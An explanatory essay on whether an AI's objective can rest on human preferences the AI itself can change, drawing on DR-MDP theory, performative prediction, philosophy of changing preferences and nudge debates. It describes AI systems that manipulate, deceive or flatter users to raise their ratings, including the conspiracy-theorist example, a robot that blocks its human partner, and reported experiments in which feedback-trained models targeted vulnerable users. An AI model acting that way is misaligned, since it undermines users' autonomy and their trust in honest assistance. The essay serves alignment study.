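# Can an AI's objective be defined by human preferences that the AI itself can change?

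## What the circularity objection says, and in what sense it is right

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Most methods treat what a person wants as fixed. Developers learn a scoring rule from the person's feedback, then train the system to score well on it. But what people want changes, and talking to an assistant every day is one of the things that changes it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her later satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may work better than holding her to the diet. Alice then ends up content with her fast food. If her contentment is the measure of success, the assistant has succeeded partly by changing the preferences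 that determine whether she is content.

The circularity objection is that human preferences cannot measure how well an AI is doing if the AI can change them. People who raise it tend to combine three complaints that need separate answers. The first is that an objective cannot be mathematically well defined if it depends on what the AI does to the person, which is mistaken. The second is that incompatible courses of action, or none, will satisfy the instruction "do what the person wants". This is true in some cases and false in others, and it is possible to state which. The third, which is correct, is that Alice's approval cannot justify what the assistant did if the assistant manufactured that approval.

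### Is the objective well defined?

A Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time, has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. A policy (π) is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the decision-maker looks for the one that collects the most reward on average. Carroll and colleagues add a person to this model and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The person's evaluative state (θ) is everything about them at a given time that affects how they would rate an action or an outcome, including their moods, beliefs and values. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

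In their simplest example, at each step the AI either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or does nothing, and he returns to his natural state. The scores are as follows.

| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows Bob conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies at every step, whatever state Bob is in when the AI acts. Natural Bob objects to showing the conspiracy material even to a future Bob who has come to enjoy it, and the theorist wants it shown even to a Bob who has recovered.

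Now take any rule U(ξ) that gives a number to a complete history ξ, meaning the full record of world states, evaluative states and actions from start to finish. Carroll and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 2, that for every such rule there is an ordinary Markov decision process, with one fixed reward function, in which exactly the same policies are optimal. They prove it by building the process:

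- The new state contains everything that has happened so far, evaluative states included.
- Each step appends the latest action and the resulting states to that record.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ).

Under any given policy, each history has the same probability in both the new model and the old one, and the total reward along it is U(ξ). Each policy therefore has the same expected total in both models, so the same policies are optimal.

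A rule can give a definite answer even if it looks circular because the AI influences the preferences it is scored by. Suppose Bob starts out natural and the AI acts twice, each time either showing him conspiracies or doing nothing, so there are four possible histories. Let U score both steps by Bob's evaluative state at the end. Doing nothing twice scores 20, showing him conspiracies twice scores 200, showing them and then stopping scores −90, and showing them only at the second step scores 0. Under this rule, the AI should show him conspiracies twice. These scores can be computed without first knowing which history is best, because the actions in each history determine Bob's final evaluative state, and that state determines the score the AI receives once the history is complete.

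The construction can require a lot of computation and memory, but that doesn't make it ill-defined. Bob's problem has more than a billion histories over just thirty steps. Some rules need far less memory, such as the real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's state at that step and so needs only the current θ.

The theorem, however, takes U itself as given. If U had scored both of Bob's steps by his natural row, doing nothing twice would still have scored 20, but showing conspiracies twice would have scored −200. That is also a valid ordinary problem, with the opposite solution. Carroll and colleagues say explicitly that the reduction does not help decide between the two problems.

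Treating θ as one more fact about the world does not avoid the choice. The idea is to put Bob's evaluative state into the state description and use a single reward function that takes it as an input, so that the context is meant to settle which evaluation applies. Carroll and colleagues give two readings of this move. On the first, the AI scores each step by the evaluative state at that step. This is a choice of U, made without argument. Each transition involves two evaluative states, one before the action and one after, and the rule uses only the first. On the second reading, the enlarged model leaves the choice open, so it still has to be made.

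The underlying problem is that θ has two roles. It records what Bob is like at a given moment, and it specifies whose opinion is used to evaluate an event. Adding θ to the state handles only the first. When the AI shows conspiracies to a Bob who already believes them, the enlarged reward function must still assign that event a single number, which could be natural Bob's −100 or the conspiracy theorist's 100. A person can have a strong view now about a future in which they are happily manipulated, and a model in which only the future self rates the future cannot represent that view.

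### One standard, two verdicts or none

Choosing the policy that the resulting person ranks first is circular, but the circularity is harmless if some policy is optimal under every evaluative state the person could reach. Every self the AI might produce would then rank that policy first, so it would make no difference whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. Bob's problem is ambiguous because natural Bob's top-ranked policy is never to show him conspiracies, while the theorist's is always to show them.

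When the person is going to change, the natural way to make "do what the person wants" precise is to require that a policy be self-ratifying, meaning that it is best according to the evaluative state it produces. A policy either meets this condition or fails it, and Theorem 2 does not guarantee that exactly one policy will meet it.

Two policies are self-ratifying if we set aside the opening step, before the AI has had any effect. If the AI never shows Bob conspiracies, he stays in his natural state, and natural Bob values that policy at 10 a step and the alternative at −100. If the AI always shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist, and the theorist values that policy at 100 a step and the alternative at −100. A policy that switches between the two produces both Bobs, so it would have to be best by both their standards, and no policy is. The test therefore leaves two opposite policies and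 provides no reason to prefer either.

By contrast, neither constant policy is self-ratifying in Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If the assistant does nothing, Derek keeps his ambition and thinks it should have pushed him. If it pushes him, he becomes a poet, is averse to the life, and thinks the assistant should have left him alone.

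Philosophers of well-being have described both patterns in cases that don't involve AI. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) illustrates Bob's pattern with a philosopher who is choosing between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he ends up living. He illustrates Derek's with someone who will want to be unmarried if married and married if unmarried. Bykvist represents such cases with a grid in which each row gives one possible self's ratings of the possible lives. These are his numbers for the marriage type.

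| Who is rating | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| The person living A | −2 | 0 |
| The person living B | 8 | 6 |

Each self rates the other life higher, whereas in the career case each self gives its highest rating to the life it is leading.

Machine learning has a well-developed theory of problems with this structure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The AI's policy corresponds to the bank's model, and the person's evaluative state corresponds to the data the model brings about. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that model produces.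 A self-ratifying policy is the counterpart of a stable model.

Their coin example shows that the stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. The coin's bias depends on a visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and also on the forecast. If the forecaster announces ½ + mX as the chance of heads, the true chance becomes ½ + μX + εmX, where μ is the bias the coin would have had anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. With squared error as the penalty, the stable forecast has m = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has m = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = 1, the stable forecaster announces 75%, and the chance of heads becomes 75%. The optimal forecaster announces about 83%, and the chance becomes about 77%. The optimal forecast is wrong, but its expected error is lower (0.183 against 0.1875). Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided, and lopsided coins are easier to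 predict, so a forecaster that cares only about low error will increase the coin's bias even if it has no interest in the coin itself.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses game theory to describe the difference between stable and optimal points. Stable points correspond to Nash equilibria, where each side's choice is best given the other's. Optimal points correspond to Stackelberg equilibria, where a leader commits to a choice by anticipating how the follower will react. An AI that chooses an optimal policy in this sense takes into account how the policy will change the person who judges it.

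Bob has two stable policies. If the theorist's score of 100 counts as better than natural Bob's 10, the only optimal policy is to make him a theorist. Derek has an optimal policy, but none of the constant policies is stable for him. Carroll and colleagues score his life as a poet at −10 per step by the preferences he has later, and when each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, doing nothing scores highest. The AI would then be following a policy that the resulting Derek thinks is mistaken.

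These difficulties shrink under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which the forecaster keeps fitting a new model to the data produced by the last one. They show that this converges on a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough around its minimum) and the data don't change too much when the model does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A later overview, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), gives the bound as ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ the strength of the curvature and β the smoothness constant. Below that bound there is exactly one stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also find that, under similar assumptions, all stable and optimal models lie close together.

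Applied to people, this suggests that the circularity matters little when an AI only slightly affects someone's evaluations and the person distinguishes clearly between better and worse options. A navigation app that marginally shifts someone's taste in routes probably meets these conditions. Bob's case clearly does not, since one action reverses all his rankings. The comparison with people is imperfect because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This holds for Bob by stipulation, but real people remember what happened to them and may respond differently the second time.

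Choosing the optimal policy would break the tie between Bob's two policies, but it requires comparing strength of feeling across selves, and whether such comparisons make sense is contested. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking for stability involves a single model and the data it produces, whereas checking for optimality means comparing every model on its own data. With forecasts, this comparison is laborious but meaningful, because squared error is the same quantity for every model. With people, it requires that the theorist's 100 and natural Bob's 10 lie on a common scale. Self-ratification requires only each self's ranking of the options.

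Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could ensure Bob reports his scores honestly. Suppose there are ten steps, and Bob scores each one according to his preferences at that step. Always showing him conspiracies earns −100 once and 100 nine times, for a total of 800, while doing nothing earns a total of 100. A defender of this way of adding up might reply that if natural Bob really minded, he would have given a score lower than −100. If he gives −801, the total for exposure drops to 99 and doing nothing wins. But if natural Bob may adjust his score to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist he becomes. Raising each of the theorist's scores from 100 to 101 makes exposure win again, at 108, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

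One might try randomising for Derek. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) extends stability to institutions that draw at random from several models, and something similar is possible with Bykvist's marriage grid. Suppose a fair coin decides between lives A and B. Half of the resulting selves rate A at −2 and half rate it at 8, an average of 3. For B the ratings are 0 and 6, which also average 3, so there is no reason to change the odds. But this again averages feelings across selves, and it is little comfort to the person concerned, who will wish for the other outcome however the coin lands.

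Richard Jeffrey proposed a related idea in decision theory in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He recommended choosing an option that still looks best when you suppose you have finally decided on it, and he called such options ratifiable. In his cases the decision changes what the agent should believe about the world, whereas Bob's AI changes the judge's preferences. But the same difficulties arise, since some problems have several ratifiable options and some have none.

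Even so, the standard is not empty. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap argued in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993) that circular definitions can have definite content if one reads them as rules for revising a guess. One starts with a hypothesis about what the term applies to, uses the definition to get a new hypothesis, and repeats. Applying this procedure to "the policy that the resulting person would think best" amounts to the retraining loop above. In Bob's case, the procedure returns whichever policy one guesses first, just as "this sentence is true" is consistent whether one supposes it true or false. In Derek's case, the guess flips every round, as it does with "this sentence is false". In the simplest of Bykvist's grids, the person living A rates A at 10 and B at 5, and the person living B rates A at 20 and B at 10, so every starting guess leads to A and stays there. A standard defined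 by preferences the AI can influence therefore gives definite guidance in that kind of case, but not in cases like Bob's and Derek's, where the AI's influence is strong enough to reverse the ranking.

### Where its authority would come from

Suppose the AI has made Bob a conspiracy theorist, and Bob says he is glad of it. Ordinarily a person's approval counts in favour of what someone did for them, because the person might have withheld it. But Bob would also have approved if the AI had left him alone, so his approval carries no information about which course was right. Derek's complaint is equally worthless as evidence, since he would have complained whatever happened. In the grid where both selves prefer A, approval is informative because it follows one choice and not the other.

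The circularity objection supports only a narrow conclusion. Most people brought up in a religion, a language or a trade come to value it, and would have come to value a different one if raised in it. That doesn't mean their parents wronged them or that their attachment is fake. But if the upbringing was justified, something other than the grown child's endorsement justified it. Likewise, Bob's later contentment may be sincere, and may matter a good deal to how his life goes, but it cannot be what entitled the AI to produce it.

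Carroll and colleagues argue that the whole pattern of scores and transitions cannot, in general, determine the answer without trusting any single Bob. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Energised Diana gives a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the nudges even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, and only the labels differ. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure must therefore recommend the same thing for both of them. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, any such rule gets at least one of them wrong.

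The argument requires only that the correct answers in the two cases could differ. It doesn't require that nudging Diana be clearly right, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim that it is. They worry that it might be paternalistic, and in their table of verdicts they mark nudging her as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. Someone could consistently reply that both should be left alone, but that conflicts with much of what people want from trainers, teachers and therapists, who often help by getting a person past a reluctance that the person later disowns.

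Carroll and colleagues overstate their argument in one place. They imagine a combined problem in which the AI may start out facing either Bob or Diana, and conclude that any choice of U will go wrong for one of them. But a rule that used the labels "Bob" and "Diana" could treat the two differently and avoid this, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that special-purpose rules are easy to write for toy examples. Their argument shows only that a general rule fails if it relies on structure alone. This is still the interesting case, because an assistant in open-ended use will meet far too many people like Bob and Diana for anyone to label them in advance.

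The obvious reply is that the model omits relevant facts. Conspiracy material misleads and exercise does not, or the converted Bob has worse information about the world and the energised Diana doesn't. With those facts added, the two cases no longer look alike. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant facts in practice, especially as scores. The reply may well be correct, but it distinguishes Bob from Diana by how the change came about and whether it tracked the truth, not by what each prefers afterward. Accepting it therefore means giving up the idea that the person's evaluative state alone defines the objective.

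Another reply appeals to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should change. Bob may have a settled wish not to become a conspiracy theorist, but an AI that can change his preferences can presumably change that one too. *The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay about aligning AI with people whose own motives conflict, argues that taking such preferences into account just moves the problem up a level, where the conflict is between different equilibria of preferences and higher-order preferences together. The essay suggests that people have many of these equilibria, perhaps infinitely many. It offers this as an intuition, without proof, though even Bob's simple case has two.

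The worry didn't originate with AI. Richard Brandt raised it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) against the view that a person's good consists in getting what they want. Wants change over a lifetime, so anyone trying to satisfy a person's desires as fully as possible must first decide which of them count. Brandt's example is a child who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster but no longer wants to at fifty. Brandt thought there was no satisfactory way to decide, and took this as a reason to prefer an account of welfare based on happiness. One could reply by giving weight only to desires about the present, or by weighting a person's several selves, as Richard Pettigrew has proposed. But each reply relies on a principle for weighing preferences that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

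Bykvist extends the point from changes over time to differences between the lives a person might lead. He argues that two attractive principles contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it if she were living it. The second, which he calls Dominance, is that if she would prefer life A to life B whichever of them she was living, then A is better for her than B. Suppose she would rate A at 0 and B at −2 if she were living A, and A at 8 and B at 6 if she were living B. She would be neutral about A if she were living it, so by the first principle A is not good for her. She would favour B if she were living it, so B is good for her. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so A is not better than B. But she would prefer A to B whichever she was living, so by Dominance A is better.

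Both selves rank A above B, so an AI that asked either of them which life to bring about would hear "A". An AI that went by how people rate the life they are leading would instead bring about B, because 6 is more than 0. Carroll and colleagues report the same split in their model, where the policy that maximises people's ratings of each moment as they live it can differ from a policy that is optimal under every one of their evaluative states. Agreement among selves therefore protects a standard based on their rankings, but not one based on how satisfied they say they are.

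Bykvist considers the suggestion that well-informed people would not have such unstable preferences. If the bachelor knew that he would not favour being married once he was married, perhaps he would stop wanting to marry. Bykvist grants that this works for attitudes that people hold only on the condition that they will keep holding them, but it fails for ideals. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares, so telling him about that future will not make him stop wanting it. Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy theories looks like an ideal, and Derek's ambition to write poetry probably does too.

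Bykvist avoids the problem by rejecting the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better. On his view, how a person feels about a life while leading it counts towards its goodness, but how they would have felt about it had they never led it does not. This has considerable appeal as a theory of well-being. A monk's life is no worse for him because he would have hated the thought of it at twenty. If an AI took this theory as its objective, however, the person's preferences before the change would carry no weight, and with Bob's numbers on a common scale, the objective would favour making him a theorist.

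It also addresses how well a life goes for the person living it, which does not settle the question Bob's situation raises, whether someone else may steer a person into that life. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* comes closer to that question by requiring that, as far as is reasonable, each person should be able to recognise a public standard of welfare as covering what she wants for herself, weighted as she would weight it. But Voorhoeve has questions of justice in mind, where the person and her wants are already given, whereas an AI that can shape its user can ensure that she recognises whatever standard it has been following.

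As a safeguard, Bykvist assumes from the outset that the attitudes in his grids are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that any others have already dropped out. This filter might keep Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories out of the comparison. But Bob's protection then depends on the filter, which works only if the AI cannot also change what passes through it.

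## Judging the AI by the preferences it produces

Suppose nobody supplies such a filter, and the AI is judged only by the evaluative states that its own actions produce. Carroll and colleagues define two objectives of this kind. In both, H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its score, and R(θ; s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in evaluative state θ gives the AI for taking action a in world state s and moving the world to s′.

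Real-time reward, as before, uses the person's state at each step:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0 to H − 1.

Final reward scores every step by the evaluative state the person ends up in:

U_final(ξ) = Σ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

Neither formula contains an anchor, meaning a standard that stays the same whatever the AI does to the person.

Leaving Bob alone earns 10 per step under either objective, or 10H over H steps. If the AI shows him conspiracies at every step, natural Bob rates the first exposure −100, then becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one 100. Real-time reward therefore totals −100 + 100(H − 1). Final reward totals 100H, because it uses the theorist's ratings for every step, including the first.

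| Horizon | Do nothing (either objective) | Always influence, real-time | Always influence, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 30 steps | 300 | 2,800 | 3,000 |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob earns the AI more than leaving him alone if the interaction lasts at least three steps. The first exposure earns 110 points less, but each later one earns 90 more, so two later exposures more than make up the loss. Under final reward, influencing Bob earns more even in a single step, because he rates the action with the preferences it gave him.

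Final reward can also give an AI reason to change someone's preferences back. For Derek, the reluctant poet, Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy under final reward pushes him to write at every step but the last, and then does nothing. Stopping presumably lets his old ambition return, so that he looks back with approval on a life he disliked while living it.

Developers already use something close to each objective. Those who train recommender systems by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) usually reward clicks or other engagement. Each click reflects the user's state at that moment, including any effects of earlier recommendations, so adding up the clicks amounts to real-time reward. Training a chatbot over whole conversations would be similar if users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply. If they gave only one rating, at the end of the conversation,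 the objective would be closer to final reward.

Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to final reward even in the standard way of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare finished responses. An annotator chooses after reading the responses, so flattery or hidden faults in either one may already have influenced her judgment. They concede that this stretches the idea of preference change. The analogy requires every annotator to approach each response in the same frame of mind, and the model learns to sway the annotator, who may not be its eventual user.

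### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, that doesn't depend on the particular numbers in Bob's case. It covers problems with two evaluative states, an original θ_old and an altered θ_new, in which the outcome of every action is certain. The person moves to θ_new only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a world state that it can reach, and the person cannot return to θ_old.

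For any policy π, let r̄(π, s, θ) be its average real-time reward per step over an endless run that starts from world state s and evaluative state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the world state just after the influencing action. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never take the influencing action. In words, the altered person would on average give higher ratings than the original person gives under the best policy that leaves them as they are. If so, then beyond some horizon every policy that is optimal under real-time reward alters the person.

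In the proof, moving the person to θ_new takes a finite number of steps. The AI may get terrible ratings during those steps, but this loss happens only once. After that it gains more than ε per step on average, so the gains eventually outweigh the loss, however large it is. A finite problem has only finitely many policies to beat, so one sufficiently long horizon works for all of them.

The theorem does not quite apply to Bob as described, because he recovers as soon as the AI leaves him alone. If his conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

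"Sufficiently long" can be very long. If the AI loses 1,000 points at the outset by altering someone, and this raises their average rating from 10 to 10.1, it recovers the loss only after about 10,000 steps. The theorem also concerns plain sums, whereas many training methods count a point earned t steps from now as γᵗ points, for some γ below 1. Over an endless run, always influencing Bob is then worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), and leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − γ), so influence scores higher only if γ is above 0.55. Developers commonly set γ at 0.9 or higher, which would still favor influence in this example.

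The condition also doesn't separate bad influence from good. A tutor whose pupil comes to love Italian could satisfy it as easily as the AI that converts Bob. Theorem 1 shows that real-time reward gives an AI with a long enough horizon a reason to change people whenever the changed person would be easier to please, regardless of how the AI changes them.

### Comparing the ratings of different selves

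The theorem's condition subtracts one self's ratings from another's, so the answer can depend entirely on the scale each self uses. Suppose the theorist's ratings are all divided by ten, so that he gives 10 to conspiracy material and −10 to being left alone. His preferences haven't changed, since he would still rank any two policies in the same order. But under real-time reward, constant influence now scores −100 + 10(H − 1), or 10H − 110, which is 110 less than inaction at every horizon. Under final reward, the two policies tie at 10H. If the ratings are divided by nine instead, influence again scores higher than inaction under real-time reward, but only at horizons of 101 steps or more.

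In ordinary decision theory, multiplying a person's utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it is harmless, because the new function represents the same choices. Such rescaling causes problems when we add together the utility functions of different selves.

Adding a constant to one self's ratings can reverse the answer too. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by the same margin. Yet under real-time reward the AI should influence the person at every step except the last, because that keeps them in the state with the higher ratings. Over three steps it collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for inaction. Subtracting 20 from both of the altered self's ratings makes them identical to the original self's and removes the AI's reason to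 intervene. With a single reward function, an extra 20 at every step could not affect which policy is best, since every policy would collect it. Here the AI collects it only while the person is in the altered state, and the AI's policy determines how long that lasts.

Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the person's wishes in this case, since both selves agree. A defender of real-time reward could reply that both selves are mistaken. The altered person gets a reward of 20 or 25 a step, compared with 5 for the original person, and people do sometimes resist changes that would make them much happier. This reply has some force only if the difference of 20 between the two selves' rewards is meaningful.

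Whether ratings from different evaluative states can be compared depends on how they were obtained. Many reward models learn from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which the chance that someone prefers one option to another depends on the difference between the options' scores. If people always compare options from within a single evaluative state, adding 20 to every score in that state changes no predicted choice. These comparisons therefore cannot show whether the altered self's ratings are really 25 and 20 or 5 and 0, and the case for influence depends on which pair is right. Clicks do come in a common unit, but a click from habit counts as much as a click from delight, so counting clicks does not give a common measure of how well someone's life is going.

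A designer could impose a common scale, for example by setting each self's worst rating to 0 and its best to 1. Bob's AI would then score H − 1 points for constant influence and H for inaction, so inaction would always score one point higher. That suits Bob, but by the same rule a personal trainer should never nudge tired Diana. The scale also gives a self who barely cares which policy the AI follows as much weight as one who cares intensely. Choosing it is a moral decision about how much each self counts, and the designer can't derive that decision from Bob's ratings.

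Even with a common scale, real-time reward assumes that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. Philosophers dispute this too. James Griffin criticised the "totting-up" model of well-being in 1986, and others have argued that the shape of a life matters in its own right, so a life that improves may be better than one with the same moments in reverse order.

### Should the person living the moment have the last word?

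The intuitive argument for real-time reward is that only the person living through a moment experiences it, so only that person's evaluation of it should count. This is clearly right for passing states such as hunger. Someone who was hungry at eight and has since eaten doesn't want a second breakfast at nine, and an assistant that kept serving food because of the earlier preference would be unhelpful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that becoming full should even count as a change of preferences. The argument is also strong for pain. If a medicine makes an agonising afternoon tolerable, the patient's dread that morning is a poor guide to how the afternoon went.

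The defence is weaker when people care about more than how a moment feels, as natural Bob does when he objects to a future in which he will be a contented conspiracy theorist. There is a good case for asking the person living through the moment if who that will be is already settled. But an AI that can change people helps determine who it will be, and the principle "ask whoever is there" doesn't settle who should be there. Real-time reward favours whoever would give the highest ratings.

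Carroll and colleagues describe a milder example, based on the cooking video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make soup together. At first the person likes only delivering finished plates, but she comes to enjoy whichever task she is doing. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block her way to the plates until she gives up and carries onions. She may well end up having more fun, but she would still have grounds for complaint about the robot's behaviour, and real-time reward reflects those grounds only while she minds.

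Final reward instead assumes that people's judgement generally improves with time. A pupil who resented piano practice at ten may be a better judge of it at twenty because of what she has learned in between. But final reward uses a person's latest preferences whether that person has learned something or merely been worn down. Carroll and colleagues consider it the more dangerous of the two objectives because it doesn't count the person's initial objections at all.

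### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Policymakers already face a version of this problem. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defended reminders, warnings, default options and other ways of steering people's choices without restricting them, with the aim of making people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) asks whether this refers to people's judgement before the nudge or after it.

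Often it makes no difference whether we judge an influence by the preferences a person had before it or by the ones they have after it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders, which he is glad to get. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets finally get him to quit. Both men would have welcomed the help beforehand, and they welcome it afterwards. Sunstein thinks that cases like Ted's are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70 per cent said they did. He calls this a preliminary test, and it shows only that people admit to the problem, not that they would agree to a particular remedy.

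In other cases, it matters a great deal whether we use a person's earlier or later preferences. Suppose Jonathan likes making phone calls while he drives. After seeing some vivid warnings, he stops, and now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. He would have considered the warnings unwelcome before they changed his mind, but now he thinks they did him good.

Mary's case is harder still. Her insurer enrols her by default in Bronze, a cheap health plan, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. If the default had been Gold, which costs more and covers more, she would have liked that and stayed with it. She had no preference beforehand, so we have only her later judgement to go on, and either default would lead her to approve of the plan it gave her.

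Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't decide between Mary's two plans. Someone has to ask directly which would be better for her welfare, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. But he maintains that the test still rules out some nudges. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, after which she eats salad and likes it. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test.

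Requiring that people approve afterwards constrains a cafeteria manager, who can do little to change Gretchen's tastes. The constraint weakens as the ability to change tastes grows, and it would not limit an AI that could make Gretchen like anything. Sunstein recognizes the danger and cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He replies that if the concern is subjective welfare, whether people approve afterwards is still highly relevant. That is true, and the test would rule out an AI that left people miserable. But it is only a minimum requirement, and cannot select among the many ways of leaving people content.

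The economist Robert Sugden objected that on one reading the test is straightforwardly paternalistic. Sunstein answers that he and Thaler are open about their paternalism and that the test is meant to constrain it. He compares their approach to a satnav, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. The analogy shows that the test works best when people have already chosen their goal, as Luke has when his text messages help him reach it. The AI that shows Bob conspiracy theories instead changes what he wants.

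The test has most difficulty with what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry defines these as experiences that radically change both what a person knows and what kind of person they are, including their core preferences. It gives falling in love for the first time as an example. Carroll and colleagues read a 2019 paper by Paul and Sunstein as claiming that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that this test is indeterminate for transformative decisions because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think a direct appeal to welfare may resolve some of these cases, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be measured against each other.

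They also give two reasons why choosers' judgements have authority, and neither transfers easily to an AI that shapes the chooser. The first is that people are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. But Mary knows only the plan she is on, whether Bronze or Gold, and has to guess what the other is like, so a favourable report from her under each plan would not amount to a comparison. The second reason is respect for choosers. *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) connects the test with the liberal political tradition, which treats choosers' own judgements as authoritative. But it is hard to see how an AI respects someone's judgement by deferring to an opinion that it gave them.

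Pettigrew argues that a person's later approval of a nudge can mislead when the nudge was illegitimate, for instance because it manipulated them into different preferences. Carroll and colleagues summarise his proposal as requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. This protects Bob, whose natural self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it also seems to rule out the warnings that stopped Jonathan from phoning while driving, unless his earlier judgement gave some weight to how he would see things later. Pettigrew allows for this, since the judgements in his proposal can take into account a person's values at other times.

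### What experiments and usage data measure

How much AI systems change people's evaluations is an empirical question. Studies have measured approval, behaviour and belief, among other things, and it is easy to mistake a change in one of these for a change in what someone wants.

Besides work on simulated recommender systems, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is the closest experimental test of an objective without an anchor. Williams and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train language models on positive feedback from simulated users, in settings that resemble practical use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer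 could easily miss this behaviour, because at that rate a random sample of fifty users would include no vulnerable ones more than a third of the time.

Williams and Carroll measured approval from simulated users, so their experiment gives no evidence about how easily real people's preferences shift. It does show what training on approval can teach a model, which is worrying enough for a system that learns from user feedback. A deceived user who gives a thumbs-up rewards the deception even if her values haven't changed.

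The same goes for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people or agree with them. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others as evidence of it, and note that a system learning from feedback may infer that people prefer sycophantic responses. A rater who gives a flattering answer a high rating shows what she approves of at that moment, but the flattery may not have changed her preferences.

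*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the assistant might be undermining people's grasp of reality or their control over their own lives. About one conversation in 300 showed markers of severe vulnerability in the user. Roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which would mean about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Software development and similar work made up about 40% of use and carried minimal risk, so the danger was concentrated in the rest. Conversations in which harm appeared to have happened were rarer than those in which it might happen.

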